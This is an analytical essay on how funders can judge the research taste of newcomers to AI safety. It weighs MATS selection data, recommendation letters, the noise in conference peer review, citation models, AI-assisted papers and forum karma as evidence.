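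A programme's acceptance rate alone can't show what share of its fellows are excellent, because it also depends on who applies. Suppose that 300 people apply, 60 of them excellent, and that the programme admits 80% of the excellent applicants and 10% of the rest. It admits 48 excellent fellows and 24 others. If applications rise to 2,000 but only 60 are still from excellent people, the same process admits 48 excellent fellows and 194 others. The acceptance rate halves from 24% to 12%, while the excellent share of fellows falls from two thirds to one fifth. A programme can avoid this by raising its standards as applications increase, but only if it has signals good enough to identify the excellent applicants.

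Kidd also said that measures of fellows' technical ability had consistently increased, citing mentor ratings, job placements and coding test results. The coding test is weak evidence because its results were not positively correlated with mentors' ratings among the fellows MATS admitted. Mentor ratings did not rise steadily over the last three cohorts before the exchange. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, they averaged 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16 in cohorts 6 to 8, then 7.52 in cohort 9, which started after the exchange. Kidd may have had earlier cohorts in mind. Stable averages do not confirm the decline Habryka described, because mentors may rate fellows against what they have come to expect, and the mentors themselves change.

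Habryka suspected that any rise in ratings came from a change in mentors. If more mentors mainly wanted machine learning skill, and MATS got better at finding people with it, ratings would go up even as fellows' strategic judgment declined. He asked to see the ratings broken down by mentor. Kidd said he was basically correct. Kidd said that mentors increasingly cared most about the ability to carry out research and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, a shift he considered "a feature, not a bug".

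For a funder reading references, that admission matters more than the dispute about quality. If mentors mainly want people who execute well, they will recommend those people, and the funder will learn little about problem choice from a strong endorsement, even when the fellow had plenty of freedom. Habryka also thought that most of the MATS mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what is most important for the field. Such a mentor could judge a fellow's experiments very well and still be a poor judge of the fellow's next question.

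Kidd and Habryka disagreed less about whether people can learn taste. Kidd said that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly also cared mainly about research ability, and thought people could learn strategy and taste on the job. Habryka agreed that they often could, but he was very pessimistic about recruiting people who did not seem to care deeply about existential risk. He also argued that a programme that supplies employees to large organizations comes under pressure to produce staff for existing teams, at the expense of people who could lead. Kidd expected mentors to value strategic knowledge more again as AI took over experimental work.

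Habryka still saw some value in MATS's selection. Kidd compared MATS with SPAR, a remote, part-time programme that had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, and bet that the average SPAR participant would have much less impact on research. Habryka replied that he had never claimed MATS would do better by accepting everyone. Kidd suggested tracking graduates of several programmes over time, which would be a far better test than either man's impressions.

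One commenter in the thread had been a fellow in cohorts 4 and 8 and guessed that quality had slipped slightly. This fellow found fewer people very impressive in cohort 8, but also fewer very incompetent. The fellow called Habryka's remark about existential risk "sadly somewhat true" but thought most of cohort 8 were very concerned about the risk. Another commenter offered an innocent explanation for a decline: people with a long-standing interest in AI safety had mostly applied to the early cohorts, so they made up a smaller share of later ones.

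A MATS mentor described a pressure that would affect references even if every mentor valued taste. Mentors may want fellows to think carefully, but a fellow's career benefits most from legible projects, whose results outsiders can easily recognize. Most projects at the latest poster session struck the mentor as rather shallow. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety, which produced some blog posts but nothing very legible, and believed this had led to deeper thinking later. For the most recent cohort, the mentor therefore chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much need to produce visible output.

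One applicant with no technical background said that kind of mentor was incredibly difficult to find, because most mentors seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses. Another commenter suspected that fellows engaged little with strategy because they had to compete for funding to extend their stay. Kidd replied that the pressure might not be that great, since MATS had accepted 75% of fellows into the six-month extension in the last programme.

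A fellow who picks a safe, legible project for these reasons may have better taste than the project suggests. The mentor is one of the few people who would know, since the mentor may have heard about the riskier question the fellow gave up. A funder could ask the mentor what the fellow would have worked on with a guaranteed salary and no need to publish.

### Referees who write many letters

There is barely any research on recommendation letters in AI safety, but there is a large study of them in economics. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) examined 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD programme between 2013 and 2019, with more than 20,000 letters from about 10,800 referees. The referees also rated applicants' academic performance, research potential, intellectual potential and writing skill, on a scale from "Exceptional"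 to "Top 50%". More than half of the ratings put the applicant in the top 5%, and referees often disagreed widely about the same applicant.

References nevertheless predicted admission to a top-ten programme better than GRE scores did. Bai and colleagues combined the ratings and features of the letters into one score and the GRE results into another. Their model implies about a 13% chance of admission for an applicant who is average on both. That chance rises to 25% if only the GRE score is one standard deviation higher, and to 32% if only the reference score is. As at MATS, this is partly circular, because the committees read the letters.

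Among the individual ratings, top marks for academic performance and writing skill went with a better chance of admission. Top marks for research potential, the closest of the four ratings to research taste, did not add to it. The committees may have distrusted referees' opinions about potential, or the halo effect may have made the four ratings too similar to separate. Letters with more words such as "outstanding" also went with better chances, while generally positive language and talk of ability went with worse ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that committees discount flattery.

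Their most useful result for funders is that referees who wrote several letters rated the same applicants less generously, on average, than referees who wrote only one, and distinguished more sharply between strong and weak applicants. An applicant 10 percentiles higher on the GRE score received a rating about 2.2 percentiles higher from a referee who wrote several letters, but only 1.6 higher from a referee who wrote one. About 69% of the referees wrote only one letter in the seven years, while the 7% who wrote five or more supplied 31% of all letters. An applicant's standing among all the people a referee had recommended also helped predict admission, beyond the rating itself.

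The advantage is modest, however. In both groups, ratings correlated with GRE scores at only about 0.2. Applicants with experienced referees had more similar GRE scores, which may hide part of the difference between the groups, but all these ratings were noisy. The frequent letter writers were also more eminent. 54% of those with five or more letters were in the top tenth of a ranking of economists, compared with 12% of those with one. Committees may have trusted them for their fame as well as their experience.

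Bai and colleagues tried to separate the two by studying the later careers of 2,456 people who applied from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 52 became assistant professors in top-ten departments. After the researchers controlled for PhD programme, better references at the time of application still predicted such a job, but GRE scores no longer did. Having two or three experienced referees also predicted a top-ten job at first, but the relation weakened and was no longer statistically clear after the same control. It was never clear for jobs in the top twenty. Experienced referees may have recognized exceptional people, or they may have helped applicants get into famous programmes that then helped them get jobs. With only 52 successes, the researchers couldn't determine how much each contributed.

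Alignment research also differs from economics in that its researchers agree less about what good work is, which makes experienced referees less dependable. Bai and colleagues assume, citing research on the profession, that the top economics programmes largely share a view of what makes a good economist. The safety researchers who rated proposals for TASTE agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. A referee who has recommended twenty people may compare them consistently and still have a view of good problems that half the field rejects.

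Funders can still easily ask mentors for comparisons. The median fellow in winter 2024–25 had a mentor with three fellows, so a mentor who takes that many in each of four cohorts has a dozen people to compare. A funder could ask such a mentor to rank the applicant among them on choosing questions and, separately, on carrying out the work. It could also keep the answers and check on the applicants a few years later to see which mentors had been right.

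## Earlier machine learning publications

Published machine learning papers are more independent evidence than a mentor's letter, which comes from someone who knows the applicant and usually wants them to do well. Funders can read the papers for themselves, and reviewers at the main conferences don't know who wrote them. But an applicant with a short record has perhaps one to three papers, mostly with co-authors, and it is hard to tell how much of each reflects the applicant's own judgment.

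### Predicting papers from papers

For cohorts 8 and 9, MATS's central reviewers graded each applicant's publication record. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* combines that grade with the rest of the application data to predict which fellows published anything after the programme. The grade contributed more than any other predictor in both cohorts. The models for cohorts 6 and 7 did not include a publication grade.

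| Cohort | Fellows | Published | AUC (95% interval) | Rough AUC from useless predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 (0.54–0.88) | 0.70 |
| 7 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 (0.54–0.94) | 0.77 |
| 8 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 (0.56–0.97) | 0.89 |
| 9 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 (0.59–0.88) | 0.75 |

These AUCs sound respectable, but MATS fitted and tested each model on the same few people. The last column shows how much that matters, assuming five predictors in the first two cohorts and nine in the others. In cohort 9, nine predictors with no connection to publishing would on average explain 9/86, or about 10%, of the variation through overfitting. That would put the average scores of fellows who published and fellows who didn't about 0.95 standard deviations apart. If d is that gap and the scores follow bell curves,

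AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The answer is 0.75, which is what MATS found.

The AUCs are therefore no evidence that applications predicted publication. The order of the predictors is better evidence. The publication grade ranked first in both cohorts, which would happen only once in 81 times if all nine predictors were useless and equally likely to rank first, so it probably carries some information. Measuring how much would require fitting the model on one cohort and testing it on another, with more people than the 21 in cohort 8.

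Even a strong link between publishing before and after a fellowship would be weak evidence about problem choice, because people publish more in both periods if they work fast, write clearly, have a productive supervisor and like questions that are sure to yield a result. Tomas, who measured how often outdated models refuse harmful requests, could do well on both measures, while Ines could do badly on both, especially if the deadline is close. Cohort 9 had only about six months to publish, so a fellow who picked a question that takes a year counted as a failure.

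When MATS instead used mentors' ratings as the outcome measure, no part of the application was a consistently strong predictor across cohorts 7 to 9. Papers may also be too common to identify the best people. In winter 2023–24, mentors of 56 MATS fellows thought 77% of the fellows could produce a first-author paper at a top conference, but only 16% could found a new AI safety research organization. Yet when the programme ended, more than 60% of the fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to their careers.

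### What one acceptance shows

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

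Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers from the 2021 conference. Two committees reviewed each paper, and neither knew that the other was reviewing it.

| | Other committee accepted | Other committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| One committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
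| One committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. If both committees had chosen papers at random, both figures would have been 23%. Acceptance is therefore informative, but different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ordinary reviews from ICLR, another leading conference, to estimate the noise in reviewing, and its closest simulation matches the 2021 result.

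Selection for a talk or spotlight was little better than ordinary acceptance at predicting whether the other committee would accept a paper. One committee selected 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. In 26 of these 54 selections (48%), the other committee rejected the paper, about the same rate as for accepted papers in general.

A funder can use these results to estimate how informative a single acceptance is. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586, which is the reliability of one committee's score, so that score correlates at about √0.586, or 0.77, with the average opinion of a very large number of reviewers. If scores are normally distributed and a committee accepts the top 23% of papers, an acceptance raises the chance that a paper is in the top 23% by that average opinion from 23% to roughly 63%.

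That estimate is for one submission. Authors can resubmit a rejected paper, and a CV doesn't list the rejections. If the decisions are independent, a mediocre paper with a 15% chance each time has a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) of being accepted within four attempts. A funder can ask applicants how many times they submitted a paper and which of their papers they think is best. In a survey at the 2021 conference, authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time.

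Reviewers' average opinion could also be wrong about which papers matter. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with the logarithm of citation counts, which kept a few famous papers from dominating the result. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which they could not distinguish from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

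Range restriction accounts for part of that difference. Accepted papers all have high scores, and the spread of those scores is about half that of all submissions. If the conference had accepted papers strictly by score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply a correlation of about 0.30 among all submissions and only 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed 0.05 is even lower, but its 95% interval just reaches 0.15. A funder can at least conclude that a high score on an accepted paper is a very weak predictor of how often people will cite it.

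The 2014 reviewers also judged whether each paper was different enough from the usual submissions to have a major impact, which is much closer to judging problem choice. Their answers correlated at 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The two committees agreed less on this question than on overall scores, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.55, so an acceptance probably reflects the soundness of the work more reliably than the value of the research question. The best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence was a sign of clear writing. They warn against judging researchers by their number of papers at top conferences, particularly early in their careers, when their few results depend heavily on chance.

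### Luck and ability over several papers

Several papers should say more about a person than one does, and a well-known model of scientific careers makes it possible to estimate how much more. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Yet some physicists' papers consistently gathered more citations than others'. The model therefore splits the impact of each paper, measured by its citations after ten years, into two factors:

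impact = Q × p

Each scientist has a Q that stays the same throughout their career. The other factor, p, is the paper's luck, which the model draws separately for each paper from a distribution that is the same for all scientists.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances of the two parts add up. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log p. Differences between scientists thus made up only 0.21/1.14, or 18%, of the variation between single papers. Averaging over n papers divides the variance due to luck by n, which gives

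reliability of the average = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n)

| Papers | Reliability | Chance that the better-cited of two researchers has the higher Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 86% |

If a funder compared two applicants with two papers each and backed the one with more citations, they would pick the person with the lower Q almost a third of the time. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 14 papers per applicant. These figures overstate how well citations indicate Q, because they assume that the funder knows how many citations each paper will have after ten years. A newcomer's papers may be only a few months old.

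These reliability estimates may be too low for another reason. Everyone in the sample had lasted 20 years in physics, and newcomers probably differ from one another more than physicists who stay that long. If the variance of log Q were twice as large among newcomers, the reliability of two papers would be 0.47 instead of 0.31.

In the model, scientists pick projects at random and then improve them by the factor Q, so the choice of project is pure luck. But if somebody consistently picked better projects, all their papers would do better and their calculated Q would be higher. A funder interested in problem choice therefore couldn't use even a perfect estimate of Q to tell whether a person chooses projects well or executes them well.

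Q may not measure ability at all. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that their equations would be the same if Q reflected something else about a scientist, such as their university. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. In each round, 90% of citations were copies of earlier ones, and the simulation copied citations to already well-cited scientists more readily. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. With random citations, this would have happened about 0.2% of the time. Early luck and copying can therefore produce apparent stars, though the simulation doesn't prove that real stars arise this way. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) suggests that if a high Q reflects any ability, it is more likely to be skill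 at marketing.

A person's papers can also have similar impact for temporary reasons. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) notes that the Q-model is meant to explain differences between people and leaves out changes within a career, such as periods when someone's best work comes close together. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, separated permanent personal factors from temporary momentum in the careers of people who publish open-source software. They compared the impact of works one step apart in a career, then two, and so on. A permanent factor should keep even distant works similar, while the effect of momentum should fade. In their main analysis, the permanent factor accounted for about a fifth of the persistence and momentum for the rest. If research careers are similar, two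 good papers from the same year may be better evidence of how the applicant was doing that year than of how they will do over the next ten.

### Three hard cases

If an applicant is second author of a strong paper and the supervisor had the idea, the supervisor deserves credit for the problem and the applicant perhaps for the experiments. Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any one collaborator hardly changed a scientist's Q, but the physicists they studied had worked with many people over decades. A newcomer whose only two papers come from the same laboratory may owe most of their apparent ability to that laboratory. The paper can still be useful if the funder asks what changed during the project. A second author who noticed that the planned experiment couldn't distinguish between two explanations, and proposed another that could, has shown taste in the wide sense. Someone who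 ran every experiment as instructed may have equally good taste but has had no chance to show it.

A strong paper on an unrelated subject, such as faster image recognition, is better evidence of research taste if the applicant chose the question. It is some evidence that the applicant can predict which experiments will work, a skill that may carry over from one kind of neural network to another. But it is almost no evidence of whether the applicant knows which safety problems are worth solving, so the funder has to judge that from the new proposal.

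The third applicant is a theorist with no papers, which matters less if few promising theorists publish early. Suppose that half of promising experimental newcomers have published, compared with a fifth of unpromising ones. A missing paper then multiplies the odds that an experimental applicant is promising by 0.5/0.8, or 0.63. If only 10% of promising theorists and 5% of the others have published, the factor for a theorist is 0.9/0.95, or 0.95, and the funder can practically ignore the missing paper. These percentages are invented, but a funder could estimate the real ones from its own past applicants.

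Established theorists do poorly on standard measures too. Simkin found only six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, was not among them. Still, 27% of the prizewinners were on the list, compared with 0.93% of all mathematicians, so citations were informative within mathematics. A funder who uses citations to compare a theorist with experimental researchers will undervalue the theorist, but using them to compare theorists with each other may be informative.

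### Papers written with AI

All of this evidence about reviewing and careers comes from a time when writing a paper took months of human work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024. Researchers who began using language models to write went on to produce more papers than similar researchers who didn't. On arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, they produced 36% more. The models may not account for all of this difference, since people may adopt them just as they become more productive.

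Kusumegi and colleagues also found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to end up in a peer-reviewed venue if they were written without a language model's help, but less likely to if they were written with it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. Polished writing used to be weak evidence that an author knew the subject. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors who can no longer rely on it will turn to authors' reputations and institutions instead.

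The same problem can affect whole papers. If a strong researcher needs three months for an ambitious paper and a weak one needs a year, few weak researchers will bother, so having such a paper is some evidence of its author's ability. It is much weaker evidence if both need two weeks. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) builds an economic model of peer review on this idea. In the model, as papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers imitate stronger ones more readily, and editors need more of their reviewers' time to tell them apart. Beyond a certain point, the amount of knowledge that reviewers verify stops growing and may shrink. These results are theoretical, but submissions are rising. Achim cites an increase of more than 30% at the publisher Springer Nature in 2025.

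AI systems can also produce entire papers automatically. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how The AI Scientist came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the text for three papers submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2025. People picked the most promising results but did not change them. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold of the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. Lu and colleagues thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, and warned that such systems could inflate people's research credentials. Models have improved greatly since that test, so a workshop paper is now weak evidence even of execution.

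Papers may not become more informative about problem choice, even if anyone can get experiments run and written up and papers differ mainly in the questions they ask. An applicant can get the question from a model as well, and the NeurIPS reviewers agreed least about potential impact. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) also separates judging whether a paper is significant from checking whether it is technically sound, which AI increasingly does at scale. Citations may become misleading for another reason. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of 41 million papers in which AI use was associated with more citations but a narrower range of topics. A funder who selects by citations could end up with many people working on the same few questions.

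Some evidence suggests less change. Ibrahim and Zaki detected no shift in the weight of the permanent personal factor after the release of ChatGPT, although their interval is wide and their data end in September 2025. AI in reviewing also seems to have had little effect so far. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, another major conference, in which decisions were almost the same whether or not a paper's reviewers were allowed limited use of language models. But 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who were barred from using language models admitted using one anyway, which would have hidden part of any effect.

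Questioning an author is the most direct way to find out what a paper shows about them. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, did this in August 2026. Shah invited authors from ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review, and spoke to authors from seven. For three papers, all with a single author, they could not answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or where it supported a claim in its abstract. For three others, they could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. Only one paper's author answered everything, and that paper contained a major error. Shah had picked papers that were already due for rejection, so the results don't show how common this is among published authors. But the journal's submissions had tripled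 in a year, and single-author submissions had risen thirteenfold. Funders can therefore rely less on a newcomer's solo paper, which used to be the clearest evidence of independent work.

Shah and three colleagues have since developed an automatic version of these interviews, called greCAPTCHA. It generates questions about a paper, including the reasons for design choices that the paper doesn't explain and the conditions under which the method would fail. In a test with 31 researchers, the scores distinguished participants' own papers from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of 0.90. One participant who had asked an AI to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand scored 1.3 on it and 51 on their own. At best, the system still misjudged about a fifth of cases, which is too many for a funder to reject anyone on its result alone.

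The interview took Shah 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, including the reading, but a funder needs it only for applicants it is seriously considering. The funder could also ask which other problems the applicant considered before choosing this one, a question that is not part of greCAPTCHA. Some participants in the test complained that they couldn't answer questions about parts a co-author had done. This would show a funder which parts of the paper were the applicant's own, though a journal might consider it a flaw in the test.

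## Reputation on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

A newcomer can write a forum post on any subject without a supervisor or a lab, and then has to answer critics in public. Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also carry scores, which a busy funder can check quickly. But a post's score is a separate signal from its text, and it depends a good deal on who voted and when.

### How votes become karma

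The *LessWrong FAQ* asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, so a vote can reflect more than whether a post is right or its subject important. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on all their posts and comments, whatever the topic, so someone with 2,000 karma may have written ten admired essays or several hundred agreeable comments.

Users with more karma have stronger votes. They can click for a normal vote or hold the button for a strong one. These are some of the weights that jimrandomh lists on LessWrong's wiki:

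| Voter's karma | Points from a normal vote | Points from a strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

According to the FAQ, this is because people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that similar weights on the Effective Altruism Forum amplify groupthink, because the users with the most karma are the most active and probably the most committed. Both points seem right. Long-standing users are more likely to notice that an idea is old, but they also share more assumptions with one another.

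Suppose two posts appear at the same moment. Three readers with 25,000 karma each give the first a strong upvote, and ten new users each give the second a normal one. The first post has 30 points and the second has 10, although more than three times as many people liked the second. According to the FAQ, LessWrong then orders its latest posts with the formula used by the technology site Hacker News. The best-known version of it is

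rank score = (points − 1) / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

After four hours the first post scores 29/25.2, or 1.15, and the second scores 9/25.2, or 0.36. If nobody else votes, the first post won't sink to 0.36 until it is about nine and a half hours old. In the meantime it appears higher on the page, where more people can see it and vote for it. LessWrong may use a different exponent, and a smaller one would make the lead last longer.

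Votes are one of several things that bring readers to a post. For logged-in users, the default front page now takes half its posts from this ranking and half from a recommendation engine, as *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* explains. Users can also follow authors, which should bring established writers some early votes that a newcomer won't get. Each week the moderators pick about three posts to feature and email to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

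The total also doesn't show how divided the voters were. If all votes count equally, 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes give the same score as 20 upvotes and no downvotes. LessWrong shows the number of votes when a reader hovers over the score, so a funder can tell a disputed post from one that a few people liked.

In 2022 LessWrong split votes on comments into approval, meaning that the comment is worth reading, and agreement. Only approval counts towards karma. *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree* had argued that a single score favours arguments for what readers already believe. A comment with high approval and negative agreement is worth a funder's attention, because people who rejected its conclusion still thought the argument worth reading. The change applied only to comments, so a post's karma still mixes approval and agreement.

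### Membership of the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment researchers, run by the LessWrong team. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, but the Alignment Forum has a separate karma score, which comes from people allowed to vote there. For a post on alignment, this score is probably more informative than LessWrong karma, though it reflects fewer voters.

The Alignment Forum had only about 50 to 100 members in 2021, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*. Members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. The administrators usually invite someone only after several existing members are excited about that person's work, and they warn that even professionals doing really great work may not qualify. Membership shows that established researchers trust someone who already has a long record. Hardly any applicants with short track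 records could have it, so a funder shouldn't hold its absence against them.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher describes being refused membership. The researcher had applied three times and got an answer only through a personal connection. In the meantime, the forum had published a long review the researcher had co-written of interpretability papers, but only members could reply to comments on it there. The researcher wrote that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier, and that the forum risked looking like an old boys' club.

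A member of the forum's team apologized and called the problem with replies a bug, but defended the high bar. Members act more as curators than as authors, and almost all the researchers the team had consulted beforehand said they wouldn't take part in an open forum. Outsiders could still post on LessWrong and hope their posts would be promoted to the forum.

Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work directly to the forum, which promised a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. A post on the forum is therefore an easier signal to get than membership, though it still depends partly on what members like to read. When the forum asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, new theoretical work on alignment scored 4.4 out of 5 and typical forecasting of advanced AI scored 2.2.

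### One false upvote

Early votes could matter even if they didn't change a post's place on the page, because readers see the score before they vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias*, a randomized experiment on about 101,000 comments posted to a social news site over five months. As soon as each comment appeared, they randomly assigned it a false upvote (4% of comments), a false downvote (2%) or neither.

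The first person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched one. Falsely upvoted comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers tended to cancel them out. The site did not sort comments by score, so the increase came from people's reaction to the number. On LessWrong, a high score brings a better position as well as this reaction.

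The effect may differ in size on LessWrong. Most readers of the site studied were not judging technical arguments, and the herding appeared in discussions of politics, business and culture but not clearly in those of economics or information technology. A single vote on LessWrong can also be worth up to 16 points, whereas the false vote was worth one.

Early upvotes would only make karma noisier if they landed on posts at random, but they are a bigger problem for a funder if well-known authors regularly receive them. Suppose two equally good posts would each end with 80 points, but only the better-known author's post gets early upvotes, which raise its final score by 25%. That post would end with 100 points, and the funder would wrongly think it was better.

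### Checking posts a year later

Each year, LessWrong users review posts that are one to two years old to see which kept their value after the initial excitement. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement for the review of 2024 posts, describes the procedure. A post needs two positive votes to enter a month of discussion, and at least one written review to enter the final vote. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10, and strength 9 uses 45.

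*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts. Of these, 196 received a review and a positive vote total, and the top 50 entered the site's permanent "Best of LessWrong" collection. In all, 363 people voted.

Nobody appears to have published a proper analysis of how well a post's first-year karma predicts its result in the review. The closest is a discussion in the comments on the *2018 Review*, the first round, in which 59 people voted on 75 posts. Readers calculated a correlation of 0.355 between karma and the vote total, so karma was associated with about 13% of the variation in votes. With so few posts, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.14 to 0.54. Excluding one post that voters had marked down heavily because of who wrote it raised the correlation to 0.425.

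Two features of the review would have weakened the correlation. The 75 posts had been filtered from about 1,500, which restricts the range, and the outcome was noisy. The median post had 17 voters, and a change of 10 to 15 points could move it by about ten places. One voter used 465 of 500 points to cast a vote of −30 against a single post.

Other factors would have strengthened the link between karma and review votes. Many of the same people probably voted both times, and they were more likely to have read posts with high karma. The karma figures may also have included votes cast during the review. One commenter noticed that review votes rose with karma up to about 150 but showed no clear trend above that, and took this as weak evidence that the most popular posts gain upvotes simply because they are popular. Another pointed out that LessWrong had introduced the choice between normal and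 strong votes halfway through 2018, which might also explain the pattern.

*Karma Police* made a similar comparison for the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users had rated posts from its whole history in a "Decade Review". The author took the 150 highest-rated posts and looked up their ranks in a list of the 371 posts with the most karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The two rankings correlated at 0.47. But more than half of the 150 weren't on the karma list, and the author ranked all of these at 1,000, so the correlation depends heavily on an arbitrary number. And because the sample contains only posts that did well in the review, it can't show how many popular posts did badly.

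*The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents*, a betting guide, counts 4,244 posts from 2024, of which 364 had at least 100 karma. Even if all 50 places in the collection went to those 364, only 14% of them would get in. On the same assumption, having 100 karma would predict selection with an AUC of 0.96, because few of the unselected posts have that much karma. So karma could separate the best posts from the rest very well and still be of little help to a funder comparing two applicants who both have popular posts. The AUC would also be partly circular, since posts with 100 karma are the ones reviewers consider by default.

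The public data would allow a better test. LessWrong lets anyone download posts and their scores, and it publishes the votes from each review. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* counts 209 posts with a review and a positive total, and adding those from 2024 makes 405. A researcher would need karma from archived copies of the site made before nominations opened, because today's scores include votes that posts gained by doing well in the review. LessWrong also multiplies each review vote by the voter's strong-vote weight, so the people with the most influence over karma also have extra influence over the review results. It publishes the unweighted votes too, so the researcher could add those up instead. With 405 posts, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.48.

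The researcher should also record how much karma each author had before publishing. If a post's score predicted nothing beyond what the author's earlier karma did, it would mostly be measuring the author's standing. It would help funders more to test whether the karma on someone's first three posts predicts how their later posts fare in the review.

The review rewards posts of lasting interest to the whole site, so even a clear yes would leave a funder unsure how well a researcher chooses problems. The betting guide cites an interpretability team's list of 45 project ideas as a good post that would obviously not make the collection. A funder judging the team's choice of problems might learn more from that list than from a prize-winning essay.

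### Reading the posts themselves

A funder can ignore the score and read what the applicant wrote. Posts are dated, so the funder can see whether someone argued for working on a problem before or after it became fashionable. A newcomer who started working on sparse autoencoders when they were popular, and wrote down what result would make them stop, showed good judgment whether or not the method later proved disappointing.

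The comments can be as useful as the post. A critic may point out that an experiment can't distinguish between two explanations, and the author may concede the point, run another test, or answer a different objection. Alex Turner's grant rested partly on such habits, which he had shown on LessWrong. Authors can revise their posts later, though, as many did during the 2018 review. They can also delete comments on their own front-page posts if they have 2,000 karma, and on their personal blog posts if they have 50. LessWrong's public moderation log is worth checking if an ambitious post seems to have attracted no criticism.

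One argument for using forum writing as a signal of research taste is that it is open to outsiders, since nobody needs a degree or a mentor to post on LessWrong. Moderators do screen newcomers' first contributions, and an outsider's post may get few readers. These obstacles don't matter much to a funder who asks every applicant for their best piece of writing and reads it regardless of its karma.

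Forum writing is also quick to check. Reading three posts and their comments might take an hour or two, whereas Habryka thought an unknown applicant required five to ten extra hours. TASTE showed that one reader's opinion is noisy, but commenters have often already found the weak points, so the funder only has to judge the replies to those criticisms.

The first objection to relying on forum reputation is that it depends partly on how well a researcher writes. Someone with an excellent question may get little attention because their English is clumsy, while a good stylist can make a minor question seem deep. Ines could easily get less karma for her lie-detector study than Tomas for his refusal counts if he wrote better. The objection applies more to karma scores than to the content of posts, because a funder who reads a post can restate its question in one plain sentence and ask who would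 act on the answer.

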